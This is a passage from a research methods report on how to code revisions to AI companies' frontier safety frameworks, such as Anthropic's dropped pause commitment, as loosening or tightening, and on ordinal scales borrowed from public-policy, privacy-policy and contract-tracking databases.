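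When Google DeepMind assesses a model at one of its misuse thresholds, it may consider the capabilities and mitigations of other public models. If a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk. It can use this argument in any assessment, without waiting for a particular event. It can also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. For the AI-research thresholds, DeepMind kept the security provision but did not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for deployment. A coder should therefore treat the misuse and research thresholds separately.

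Mentioning competitors can tighten a commitment as well as loosen it. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic promised to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's risk mitigation if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and costs no more to implement. Anthropic did not promise to delay a model while catching up. The clause can only raise Anthropic's protections, so it is a modest tightening.

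Anthropic's promise to pause also had a competitor clause, in a footnote whose history GovAI traces. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. The pause that Anthropic gave up in 2026 was therefore already conditional, which is one reason people disagree about how much it gave up.

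### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Version 3.0 has its own conditions for delaying a model. The comparison of the two versions below covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause if its safeguards are not ready | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Small |
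| All that have one, or soon will, are well protected | Pause if its safeguards are not ready | Delay until it matches their protection | Small |
| One is at or near the threshold without equivalent protection | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay | Small |
| It cannot tell | Pause if its safeguards are not ready | No duty to delay | Looser |

The main loosening is in the last row. Anthropic used to need evidence about a rival before it could relax, and it now needs evidence about its rivals before it has to delay. Anthropic expects the situation in that row to be common, writing that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which scenario applies. GovAI describes the same reversal as a change of baseline, from starting with strong mitigations and lowering them if others lagged to starting with weaker ones and raising them if others do or if Anthropic has a clear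 lead.

Version 3.0 tightens one commitment. Under the old footnote, Anthropic might have lowered even its existing ASL-3 protections in response to a rival, but it now promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. Because version 3.0 also loosens the pause commitment, the two versions of the policy as a whole are not comparable by the conduct test.

Critics argue that Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not keep risk acceptable, and that it no longer makes this promise. If both claims about the text are true, Anthropic loosened the policy. The critics also assume that the promise was useful, which makes the loosening a reason for concern. GovAI describes two ways it might have been useful: deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to others. GovAI also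 reports that some people have lost trust in the company because it let the commitment seem more binding than it was.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, largely accepts the point about the text. In a passage that GovAI quotes, he calls the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in the policy. The word "implied" matters because he maintains that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so. He argues for the change in his own name, not Anthropic's, from four premises about how the old commitments worked.

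1. Anthropic could not have met the higher standards in time. Its leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect them against state-backed attackers by then without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.
2. Pausing alone would have achieved little. A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk, and nine months of further work, including a randomised trial, produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Rivals would have treated a pause as an opportunity.
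3. The promise distorted judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have been very costly, so staff felt pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.
4. Achievable goals work better. The policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak, a goal that proved ambitious but possible. Preparation for the next level, where the goals were remote and abstract, never had the same urgency.

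The first premise is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that its highest security level, SL5, is not currently possible, but the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower.

The third premise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the promise was never firm. A promise that Anthropic could easily set aside should not have put much pressure on anyone. Both can be true if staff treated the policy as stricter than its text, which is roughly how Karnofsky describes it. But critics can reply that the strict reading had force inside the company, and that Anthropic gave up that force when it dropped the wording.

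Karnofsky also differs from Anthropic about why a lone pause would fail. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which each developer's safety depends on what the others do. Karnofsky doubts that coordination is the obstacle, because he thinks some companies would race ahead anyway. GovAI accepts that there is a collective action problem but argues that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

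GovAI first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more favourable after studying it. It thinks Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may make a similar retreat without adopting the new reports. The gains are that Risk Reports cover some unreleased models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed, and that the Frontier Safety Roadmap has concrete goals where the old policy had undefined future standards. However, Anthropic still sets those goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

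The main argument in favour compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the footnote to avoid pausing, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last. But GovAI's own suggestions show a fourth option. Anthropic could have replaced the promise with firmer ones, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

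Most of this disagreement is about effects. Only the first two questions below are about the text.

| Question | About | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Did version 2.2 require a pause? | Text | Yes, with an exception for unprotected rivals; people dispute how firm it was |
| Does version 3.0 require one? | Text | Only in limited scenarios |
| Would Anthropic have paused? | Effects | GovAI thought it unlikely; Karnofsky expects no leading company to pause for long because of such a policy |
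| Would a pause have reduced risk? | Effects | Critics see a credible warning; Karnofsky expects that it would have looked alarmist |
| Will the new procedures reduce risk more? | Effects | Karnofsky is optimistic; GovAI says it depends on implementation and on other companies |

A coder can answer the text questions from the documents and should then label the pause as loosened. That label would still be correct if Karnofsky is right that the loosening made the world safer. The new procedures get their own labels. For example, the duty to publish a Roadmap is firm, but the goals in it are not. Zhu recorded 56 loosenings, 4 tightenings and 26 additions in this revision. These counts can't show whether the additions make up for the loosenings, which depends on the last three questions in the table.

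### Four rules for ambiguous changes

A codebook needs a rule for changes that remain ambiguous after a close reading. Zhu codes any change that both loosens and tightens a framework as a loosening and flags it. Coders could instead label each dimension separately, use an "indeterminate" label, or record every defensible reading. When applied to six of the changes above, the four rules give the same result for three and different results for Meta's rule, xAI's limit and DeepMind's research threshold.

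| Change | Loosening with a flag | Split by dimension | "Indeterminate" label | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's high-risk rule | Loosening | Consequence: unresolved | Indeterminate | Looser or tighter |
| xAI's honesty limit | Loosening | Threshold looser, scope tighter | Indeterminate | Looser or tighter |
| DeepMind's research threshold | Loosening | Threshold: unresolved | Indeterminate | Looser or mixed |
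| DeepMind's stealth level | Tightening | Strength tighter | Tightening | Tighter |
| OpenAI's rival clause | Loosening | Consequence looser | Loosening | Looser |
| Anthropic's pause | Loosening | Consequence looser | Loosening | Looser |
| Share loosened | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5, with 2 unresolved | 2 of 3, with 3 left out | 2 to 5 of 6 |

These six cases were chosen because they are hard, so the shares are not evidence about revisions in general. In Zhu's full data, leaving out the mixed changes has a much smaller effect, lowering the loosening share from 75% to 70%.

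Zhu's rule has a good rationale, because someone who relied on the part of a promise that disappeared has lost something, even if the developer improved another part. But the rule biases the totals towards loosening, since one small loosening outweighs any number of tightenings in the same commitment. The bias grows with the size of the unit. A four-sentence commitment has more terms that can change in opposite directions than a nine-word one, so coders who divide the text coarsely will find more loosening. The flag lets readers remove the mixed cases if coders apply it consistently.

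Scoring each dimension separately keeps more information and treats tightening and weakening alike. It also gives complicated clauses extra weight, since xAI's single change counts twice. A developer could improve its score by adding a trivial tightening to every clause it weakens. The rule fails when a clause is tightened and weakened on the same dimension, as in DeepMind's research threshold, where "has been used" and "historical rates" both concern the trigger.

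"Indeterminate" is the most honest label for a change like DeepMind's move from "large scale" to "high-risk" deployments, which is stricter in some respects and looser in others. But coders may use it whenever a case is difficult. Many difficult cases arise when a developer replaces a precise rule with a vague one, so they are not a random sample. If those changes mostly give the developer more freedom, leaving them out of the totals understates loosening, and a developer can keep a weakened promise from being counted by wording its replacement vaguely.

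Recording all the readings spares coders from having to choose one, but it takes longer and can produce a range too wide to be useful. Readers may also quote whichever end of the range suits them. Coders need a limit on what counts as a reading, because an imaginative coder could otherwise find two directions in almost any edit. A sensible rule is to require, for each reading, an example of conduct that one version allows and the other forbids.

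Coders can record each change without choosing among these rules. They answer the two questions of the permitted-conduct test with "yes", "no" or "depends on the reading", giving an example for each "yes" and noting the possible readings for each "depends". A change with two "yes" answers is mixed, and an analyst can later count it as a loosening, set it aside as indeterminate or include it in a range. Only the split by dimension needs an extra column. For Meta's rule, both answers would be "depends on the reading", with a note that they depend on whether "high" described the model before or after mitigation.

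## Scoring the size of a change with ordinal scales

A direction label records which way a commitment moved, but not how far. Microsoft's longer interval between framework discussions and Anthropic's narrower promise to pause each count as one loosening, although few readers would think them equally important. Coders can record the difference with an ordinal scale, which is a set of numbered levels ordered by strictness or size. They can score the size of each change directly, or score each version and subtract one score from the other.

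The numbers on an ordinal scale give only the order of the levels. A 3 is stricter than a 2, which is stricter than a 1, but the step from 1 to 2 may matter far more than the step from 2 to 3. Adding scores is therefore risky. Suppose a developer raises one commitment from the bottom of a four-level scale to the next level, and lowers another from the top to the level below. Whether the total rises, falls or stays the same depends on which numbers the researcher gave the levels.

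| Numbers for the four levels | Raised commitment | Lowered commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| 0, 4, 5, 6 | +4 | −1 | +3 |

All three sets of numbers put the levels in the same order, but the revision comes out as neutral under one, looser under another and tighter under the third. Anyone who adds or averages ordinal scores assumes something about the size of the steps between levels, usually that they are equal.

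Researchers who track public policies have built several large databases that use ordinal scales. Some score each change in a policy, and others score how strict a policy is at a given time.

### Databases that score each change

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a database of macroprudential policies, which are rules that limit risk to the financial system as a whole. *Digging Deeper* (Alam, Alter and colleagues, 2019) describes it as covering 17 types of policy instrument in 134 countries from 1990 to 2016. For each month, an instrument gets +1 if the authorities tightened it, −1 if they loosened it and 0 if they left it unchanged.

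These scores record the direction of each change but not its size. Alam and colleagues warn that a large change in the total does not necessarily mean a large change in policy. A regulator that tightens a limit by one percentage point in each of three months adds 3 to the total, while one that tightens it by 20 points at once adds 1.

The researchers would have preferred to measure the size of every change, but thought this might not be feasible because countries define the regulated quantities differently. They measured it for one instrument, the loan-to-value limit, which caps a mortgage as a percentage of the property's value. When regulators tightened this limit by less than 10 points, each point reduced the growth of household credit by about 0.7 percentage points after a year. For tightenings of between 10 and 25 points, the effect was about 0.4 percentage points per point. At those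 rates, a 5-point tightening would reduce credit growth by about 3.5 points and a 20-point tightening by about 8. The index scores both as +1, which hides this difference. But a score proportional to the size of the tightening would also mislead, because a tightening four times as large has only a little more than twice the effect.

Some instruments are ambiguous because they serve more than one purpose, such as reserve requirements, which central banks use for both financial stability and monetary policy. Alam and colleagues include them anyway, and list requirements that differ by currency as a separate subcategory. They record only actions they could confirm in official documents, which keeps out false entries but leaves gaps where language barriers prevented a check. As a partial validation, the effects they estimated with the simple +1 and −1 scores were in line with earlier studies.

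DEMIG POLICY, a database of 6,505 changes to migration policy in 45 countries, scores each change for direction and size (de Haas, Natter and Vezzoli, 2015, *Conceptualizing and measuring migration policy change*). A change gets +1 if it made policy more restrictive and −1 if it made policy less restrictive. Its size, called magnitude, is scored from 1 to 4 based on the answers to two questions.

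| | Affects part of a migrant category | Affects the whole category |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies an existing policy instrument | 1 (fine-tuning) | 2 (minor) |
| Introduces or removes an instrument | 3 (mid-level) | 4 (major) |

Two narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than one question about importance. But users could dispute the table's ranking of any new instrument above any modification, however few people the new instrument affects.

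The DEMIG team split mixed changes into parts and coded each one separately. Italy's 2009 security law raised the maximum detention of irregular migrants from 60 to 180 days, which the team coded as more restrictive with a magnitude of 2. The law also gave foreign graduates of Italian universities a year to find a job, which the team coded as less restrictive with a magnitude of 3. If a user multiplied direction by magnitude and added the results, the law would score −1 and appear slightly less restrictive overall. That total would be meaningless, because giving graduates more time to find work does not offset longer detention for irregular migrants.

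The team coded the direction of a change as 0 when they could not compare a government's new selection system with the old one, such as when a points system replaced selection by employers' demand. In the IMF's database, by contrast, a 0 means that nothing changed.

de Haas and colleagues also ignored what happened after a policy took effect. Germany's 1961 agreement to recruit workers from Turkey has a magnitude of only 3, despite the large migration that followed, because it covered low-skilled workers of one nationality. The researchers wanted to use the database to study the effects of policies, and the argument would have been circular if they had used those effects to set the scores. Framework coders should likewise not raise a clause's score because a later incident made it look important.

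One person coded the whole database, two colleagues reviewed the codes, and a national expert checked the data for each country. These checks probably caught many errors, but reviewers who can see an existing code may be inclined to accept it, so this kind of review is weaker evidence of reliability than separate coding would be.

DEMIG's magnitude rule can give the two loosenings at the start of this section the same score, which is odd because one concerns a pause and the other a meeting schedule. Microsoft's longer interval would score 2 because it modifies an existing commitment that applies to the whole framework. A coder could defensibly treat the conditional delay in Anthropic's version 3.0 as a modified form of the old pause promise, which would also score 2. If the coder decides that Anthropic removed the promise, the score is 4. The magnitude therefore depends on how the coder first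 matches commitments between versions.

### Databases that score the level of a policy

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker scores how strict policies were on each day from 2020 to 2022 in 185 countries and territories. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes its 25 indicators, most of which are ordinal. For schools, 0 means open as before the pandemic, 1 means open with significant precautions, 2 means closed at some levels of education, and 3 means closed at all levels.

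Governments often applied their strictest rule in only one region. Coders record that rule anyway and add a flag to show whether it is targeted (0) or general (1). The tracker then converts each indicator to a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the recorded level, N is the highest level on that indicator's scale, F is 1 if the indicator has a flag and 0 otherwise, and f is the flag's value. If there is no policy, the score is 0.

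A nationwide closure of some levels of education has v = 2 and f = 1, so it scores 100 × 2 / 3, or 66.7. If one region closes all its schools and the rest of the country leaves them open, then v = 3 and f = 0, and the score is 100 × 2.5 / 3, or 83.3. The regional closure gets the higher score even though it may affect far fewer pupils, because limited scope subtracts only half a level.

The tracker's best-known measure, the Stringency Index, is the plain average of nine such scores. All steps on a scale count equally, so the schools score rises by 33.3 points whether open schools add precautions or schools move from partial to full closure. The boundary between 0 and 1 is the hardest to apply. Hale and colleagues call it blurry and advise users not to assume a strict difference between the two levels. Across all indicators, coders who scored the same policy separately chose the same value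 about two-thirds of the time.

The tracker's documentation shows why a codebook needs worked examples. The main text has the half-point rule backwards, with the deduction for general measures. The appendix has the correct formula and applies it to sixteen indicators, so a reader can work out which version the team used. The team also revised its scales during the project. In November 2020 it widened level 1 for schools, which had covered only recommended closures, and rescored earlier entries to match.

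Outside researchers have both used and criticised the scores. *Utility of the Comprehensive Health and Stringency Indexes in Evaluating Government Responses*, a study of India, finds the unweighted indices easy to interpret but cautions that they rest on strong assumptions and do not measure compliance. *COVID-19 data are messy* praises the effort put into consistent coding but notes that a standard database may lack the variable a particular study needs.

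The Environmental Policy Stringency index of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers 13 policy instruments in 40 countries from 1990 to 2020. In *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries*, Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) score each instrument from 0 to 6, using boundaries derived from the data. A country without the policy gets 0, a policy stricter than 90% of those in force gets 6, and scores 1 to 5 divide the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles into five equal steps. For carbon taxes, each step is 10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and any tax above 50 dollars scores 6. Equal steps in dollars need not have equal effects on emissions or be equally hard to enact.

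The index weights three groups of policies equally: those that price pollution, those that limit it, and those that support clean technology. The groups contain different numbers of instruments, so a carbon tax makes up 5.5% of the index, an emission limit 8.25% and public research spending 16.5%. These differences come from the grouping, not from a judgement that research spending matters three times as much as a carbon tax. A framework scale that averages criteria within chapters would have the same problem.

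The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies* counts more generous subsidies as stricter policy because they make pollution relatively more expensive, though it isn't obvious that a subsidy is "stringent" at all. Kruse and colleagues had to fill in 15% of the values by rule, for instance by assuming that a country had no emission limit before the first one on record. They dropped two instruments from the earlier index, partly because of poor data, and the index still omits water, waste and farming. Its carbon tax scores also ignore exemptions, so a high tax that few companies pay can score 6.

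The index has better outside validation than the other three. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (Botta and Koźluk, 2014) introduced the original version and reported fairly strong correlations with other measures, including surveys of how strict people thought the policies were. The OECD still recommends treating the index as a proxy.

### When change scores and level scores disagree

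A coder can score a change directly, by reading the old and new policies together and judging the difference, or can score levels, by rating each version on a fixed scale so that an analyst can subtract one score from the other. The two methods should agree on the direction of a change, but their results can differ for several reasons. The first and third cases below apply the OECD's published boundaries to invented policies, and the second is an illustration from the IMF paper.

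| Case | What happens | Change score | Level scores | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | A tax on nitrogen oxides rises from $300 to $4,000 per tonne | +1 | 6, then 6 | No change |
| Missing item | A country with a 70% loan limit on luxury homes adds an 80% limit on other homes | +1 | Average limit of 70%, then 75% | Looser |
| Moving yardstick | A diesel tax stays at $0.50 while the pre-tax price falls from $1.00 to $0.80 | 0 | 4, then 6 | Tighter |

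The index has a ceiling because the OECD gives the top score of 6 to every tax on nitrogen oxides above $278 per tonne, although a tenth of the taxes in its data exceed $4,755. Kruse and colleagues set the boundary low to keep a few extreme values from stretching the scale. As a result, the index does not record even very large increases above it.

In the loan example, the new limit restricts lending that was previously unrestricted, but it raises the average limit, which makes the change look like a loosening. Alam and colleagues treat the missing limit as 100%, so the average falls from 85% to 75% and correctly shows a tightening. The diesel score changes because the OECD measures the tax as a share of the pre-tax price, so a change in the market price can change the score even when the government does nothing.

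The same errors can occur with frameworks. Suppose a researcher scores the protections in each risk category of OpenAI's framework from 0 to 4, and every category gets a 3. The 2023 version has four categories and version 2 has three, because OpenAI dropped persuasion. The average is 3 for both versions. If the scale has no item for persuasion, the total is 9 for both. The loss shows up only if the scale includes persuasion and version 2 gets a zero for it, which lowers the total from 12 to 9. A coder who scored the change directly would record a loosening without having to anticipate that OpenAI would drop a category.

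Level scores let readers compare any two versions, including ones several years apart, and show where a developer started. A developer that loosens a demanding promise may still promise more than a rival that never made one, which change scores alone can't show. De Haas and colleagues make the same point about countries. They suggest using level databases as a baseline for change databases, which capture unusual policies that a fixed list of indicators leaves out.

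For frameworks, that suggests recording the direction of every change and adding level scores for a few types of clause that appear in most frameworks. When the direction and the level scores disagree, the coder should check whether the clause was already at the top of the scale, whether the scale omits what changed, and whether the standard for scoring changed.

### A worked scale for external testing

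External testing suits a small ordinal scale because many developers mention it and their promises range from vague to specific. The scale below has five levels.

| Score | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about testing by outsiders |
| 1 | Outsiders may test a model if the developer decides it is worthwhile |
| 2 | Outsiders will have access or carry out tests, but the developer leaves open which models or when |
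| 3 | Outsiders will test every covered model before release |
| 4 | The same as 3, and the developer will publish the results |

In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made a firm promise of external research and government access but did not promise that anyone would test each model before release, so the score is 2. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations. These do not raise the score, because OpenAI left their timing open and an auditor could review the methods without testing the model. Version 2 leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, which scores 1. The difference is −1, which matches Zhu's label of "weakened".

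The size of the difference depends on how the researcher builds the scale and defines the item.

| Choice | 2023 version | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels, any outside testing | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Three levels: none, some, required with published results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five levels, access for governments and researchers only | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The last row uses the narrower reading of OpenAI's old promise, in which it meant access for particular groups. None of the choices makes version 2 look stricter, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

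xAI's revision of August 2025 would probably score −2 on the five-level scale, since the company dropped its promise that outside red teams would test its safeguards. It would be wrong to conclude that xAI loosened its promise twice as much as OpenAI did. The scores show only that xAI's promise fell by more levels, and a researcher who added a level between 0 and 2 would change even that comparison.

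The scale combines testing and publication, so a developer that tests at its own discretion but promises to publish any results scores 1, the same as one that promises to publish nothing. If many frameworks had this combination, publication would need its own scale. Scope should also have a separate column, because combining it with the main score could repeat the problem with the Oxford tracker, in which a strict rule for a few people outranks a moderate rule for everyone.

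Coders can apply even a clear scale differently from one document to the next. *From principles to binding rules* (2026) scores AI health policies in several jurisdictions and includes an item on independent auditing. Its author, who worked alone, rescored a sample of the policies and mostly reached the same results. A separate review then found that the author had applied a stricter standard to the United States than to Saudi Arabia on the auditing item, and Saudi Arabia's score fell from 2 to 1. Rescoring had missed the error because the author read the rule the same way both times. A better check is to compare all the clauses that received a 2 and see whether their commitments are about equally strong. Researchers can also have several people score the clauses and use an agreement statistic that treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one.

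### What does not carry over from public policy

The databases work partly because governments use the same instruments. A loan-to-value limit of 80% means roughly the same thing in two countries, although Alam and colleagues found that even financial rules often differ too much for their figures to be compared. AI developers have far less in common. Each company writes its own thresholds, and OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are based on different descriptions of danger. If two developers both require outside testing for every model above their threshold, both may score 3, even if one sets its threshold so high that it never has to test anything.

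A developer can also change the threshold that triggers external testing without changing the testing clause. Its score for external testing would then stay at 3 even if outsiders no longer tested any of its models. This is the diesel problem, except that here the developer sets the threshold. Anyone who scores a duty should also check whether the same revision changed the threshold that triggers it.

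Framework commitments also differ from government policies in legal force. A government can penalize companies that do not pay a carbon tax, but most framework commitments bind only the developer that wrote them, and it can usually rewrite them. The same score may mean more for a framework that falls under California's SB 53 than for a voluntary one, even when the wording is identical. Compliance is also harder to check. The Oxford coders could consult news reports to see whether schools were really closed, but outsiders can rarely see whether a developer gave its testers proper access.

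The OECD's method of setting boundaries needs more data than frameworks provide. It uses up to 31 years of observations from 40 countries, so one unusual tax has little effect on the percentiles. Few developers have published more than one version of their framework, so a single new framework could shift the boundaries and change all the other scores. Framework researchers have to define the levels in words, as Stelling and colleagues did for their criteria, and defend them by argument.

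They also have no outcome to test the scale against. The IMF's researchers could check whether credit slowed after a tightening, and they estimated that the effect per point shrank as the changes got larger. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much catastrophic risk falls when a developer moves from discretionary to mandatory outside testing. Until someone does, the spacing between the levels of a framework scale is an assumption, so it is safer to report how many commitments moved up or down, and between which levels, than to report an average.

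## Lessons from tracking privacy policies and consumer contracts

Privacy policies and consumer contracts resemble safety frameworks more closely than government policies do. A company writes the text, can usually revise it alone, and may not tell readers what it changed. Researchers have compared versions of these documents on a far larger scale than is possible with frameworks. Some of their methods for collecting and cleaning texts apply directly to frameworks, but others depend on having many similar documents.

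### A million privacy policies

For *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages, to collect 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites. Zhu calls their dataset the closest methodological precedent for the framework corpus.

They started with every site that ranked among the 100,000 most popular between 2009 and 2019. For each half-year, they chose the archived homepage closest to the middle of the period. A crawler then looked for a link that seemed to lead to a privacy policy, downloaded the linked page, and removed menus, sidebars and footers.

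| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Archived homepages | 5,223,228 |
| Possible policies downloaded | 1,292,420 |
| Left after removing pages that were not privacy policies | 1,071,488 |
| Left for analysis after further cleaning | 910,546 |

The crawler retrieved a page for only about a quarter of the homepages, so the researchers checked samples of the failures by hand. Of 100 homepages where the crawler had found no policy link, only four had one. They estimate that crawler errors made them miss policies for about 2% of the homepages. Without this check, they could not have told whether a site had no policy or the crawler had missed one.

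The researchers also had to decide what counted as a privacy policy. A page qualified if it concerned privacy and was legal in nature. Summaries, incomplete policies and landing pages that only linked to the full text did not qualify. The researchers labelled a sample by these rules and trained a classifier on it. When they tested the classifier on other pages, 97.9% of those it accepted were real policies, and it found 94.2% of the real policies in the test set.

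Some policies were real but belonged to the wrong company. When a domain name expires, a business may "park" it, filling the page with advertisements. At 7,092 domains, the crawler found GoDaddy's privacy policy in place of the original owner's. Comparing the original owner's policy with GoDaddy's would have recorded a complete rewrite that no company had made.

To measure updates, Amos and colleagues compared consecutive snapshots and counted a change as significant if the texts were no more than 95% similar. Updates peaked in 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. To test the connection, they listed 20 phrases related to the GDPR that had been rare in 2015. Policies from early 2018 that contained at least one of these phrases had grown by an average of 136 lines since the previous version, compared with 15 lines for the others. The medians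 were 20 lines and zero, so some very long additions pulled up the averages.

Policies also became longer and harder to read. The median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, and the median reading level rose by more than one US school grade between 2000 and 2019.

The researchers used fixed lists of terms to track particular subjects. In 2019, only 25.8% of policies mentioned web beacons, which are tiny images used to track visitors, although another team had found beacons on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites. The two samples differ, and some companies may leave the explanation to a partner's policy, but the gap is large. Few text studies have such independent evidence of what companies do.

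Term lists can also create false trends. An automated search flagged "TrustArc", a privacy certification company, as increasingly common, but the company used to be called TRUSTe, and combined mentions of the two names were stable. Google DeepMind renamed the stealth threshold in its framework, so a term search there could produce the same error.

Neither the sampling schedule nor the similarity rule would work for AI safety frameworks. Captures of Anthropic's policy on 31 March and 30 September 2026 would contain versions 3.0 and 3.4 but miss the three versions in between. Under the 95% rule, DeepMind's deletion of "can or" from its AI-research threshold would not count as a change, because two words are a tiny fraction of the document. These omissions matter little when estimating how often websites revise their policies, but they would ruin a study of individual promises.

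### Software licences and the legal default

A similarity score measures how much text changed, but not whom the change favoured. Legal researchers measured the direction of change by comparing 264 consumer software licences from 2003 and 2010. They coded individual terms, on matters such as warranties, liability and dispute resolution, as more or less favourable to the buyer than the legal default, which is the rule that applies when a contract does not mention a matter.

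American sales law normally gives a buyer an implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, unless the seller disclaims it. Suppose a contract term scores 0 if it leaves the buyer with the legal default, −1 if it is worse for the buyer and +1 if it is better. A licence that disclaims the warranty scores −1. If the seller later deletes the disclaimer, the score rises to 0 because the implied warranty applies again. A coder who counted only the seller's promises would miss this improvement, because neither version contains any.

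Over the seven years, 39% of the licences materially changed at least one term, and some changed as many as 14. The average licence became more favourable to the seller and several hundred words longer, and remained about as hard to read as a scientific journal article. Companies that were younger, larger or growing, or that had in-house lawyers, were more likely to change their terms. Sellers also used a term more often when courts had become more willing to enforce it.

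The licences became less alike in length and in how strongly they favoured the seller. The researchers could measure the difference in pro-seller bias because they had scored every licence against the same legal rules. Comparing each licence only with its own earlier version would have shown whether it had become more or less favourable to the seller, but not how much the licences ended up differing from one another.

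An outside baseline also limits the researcher's discretion. Someone who invents a scale for external testing has to decide what the middle level means, and a critic may suspect that the choice favours a particular result. The legal default reflects what legislatures and courts consider a fair bargain, so it isn't neutral, but the researcher did not choose it to suit the data.

A three-level score still misses changes that stay on one side of the baseline. The table uses as its baseline the rule in the European Union's code of practice that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. A developer scores +1 if it promises more frequent reviews, 0 if it promises the minimum, and −1 if it promises less. The first row is Microsoft's revision, with its "explicit discussion" counted as a review, and the other rows are invented.

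| Change in review interval | Direct comparison | Score against the 12-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months to 12 months | Looser | +1 to 0 |
| 6 months to 9 months | Looser | +1 to +1 |
| 18 months to 12 months | Tighter | −1 to 0 |
| 12 months to no stated interval | Looser | 0 to 0 for a signatory |

In the first row, the baseline shows that Microsoft went from exceeding the rule to just meeting it, which a direction label cannot convey. But it does not show the loosening in the second row at all. In the last row, a signatory that deletes its promise must still review its framework every year, while a developer outside the code that does the same no longer has to. A codebook should therefore record both the direction of the change and the legal baseline.

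Most framework commitments have no legal baseline. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but doesn't set a standard threshold to score them against. If a developer deletes a voluntary promise to let outsiders test its models, no general rule of contract law replaces it. Coders can use legal baselines for matters such as review intervals and the publication of changes, but they need another way to judge whether a capability threshold is strict.

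Consumer law offers a second kind of baseline, a test of fairness. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of six generative AI services, describes earlier work by Loos and Luzak, who identified terms at Google, Facebook and Twitter that would be unlikely to pass the fairness test in the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive. These included terms that let the provider change the service or end the contract unilaterally. This baseline covers more than a list of default rules, but it is harder to apply because a coder has to predict a legal judgement about fairness. A coder asked whether a framework's terms are "adequate" would face the same difficulty.

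The licence data also offer some evidence about why companies revise their terms. In *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler found that sellers were more likely to revise terms whose costs and risks they could learn about from experience, and supported this with interviews with company lawyers. Anthropic's longer evaluation interval, which followed a missed deadline, fits the pattern. But companies mostly learn how a term affects them. A developer quickly discovers that an evaluation schedule is inconvenient, but it can't learn from the catastrophe that the schedule is meant to prevent unless that catastrophe happens.

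### Recent work on platforms and AI companies

Contracts between businesses tend to change slowly. Lawyers reuse familiar wording in sovereign bonds and merger agreements even when economic conditions favour a revision. In *Introducing a New Longitudinal Corpus of Digital Contracts, 1999-2025*, Samples, Ireland and Beelen collected 861 versions of the terms of use of 50 digital platforms, about 17 per platform, and found that these terms, by contrast, were highly changeable. Such records had been rare because platforms revise their terms often and the old versions disappear from the live web (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

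This is consistent with the finding that 61% of software licences kept all their coded terms materially unchanged for seven years. Samples and colleagues used computational methods to analyse the documents' language, and a company can rewrite a document extensively without changing its legal effect. The licence study also compared only two dates, so a term that changed and then changed back would appear unchanged.

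*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. It draws on 74 versions of their privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, up to August 2025. A program split each policy into sentences, paired similar ones across consecutive versions, and labelled each difference as an addition, a deletion or a modification, finding 3,463 edits in total. Two of the researchers then assigned each edit to a topic, such as data collection or model training.

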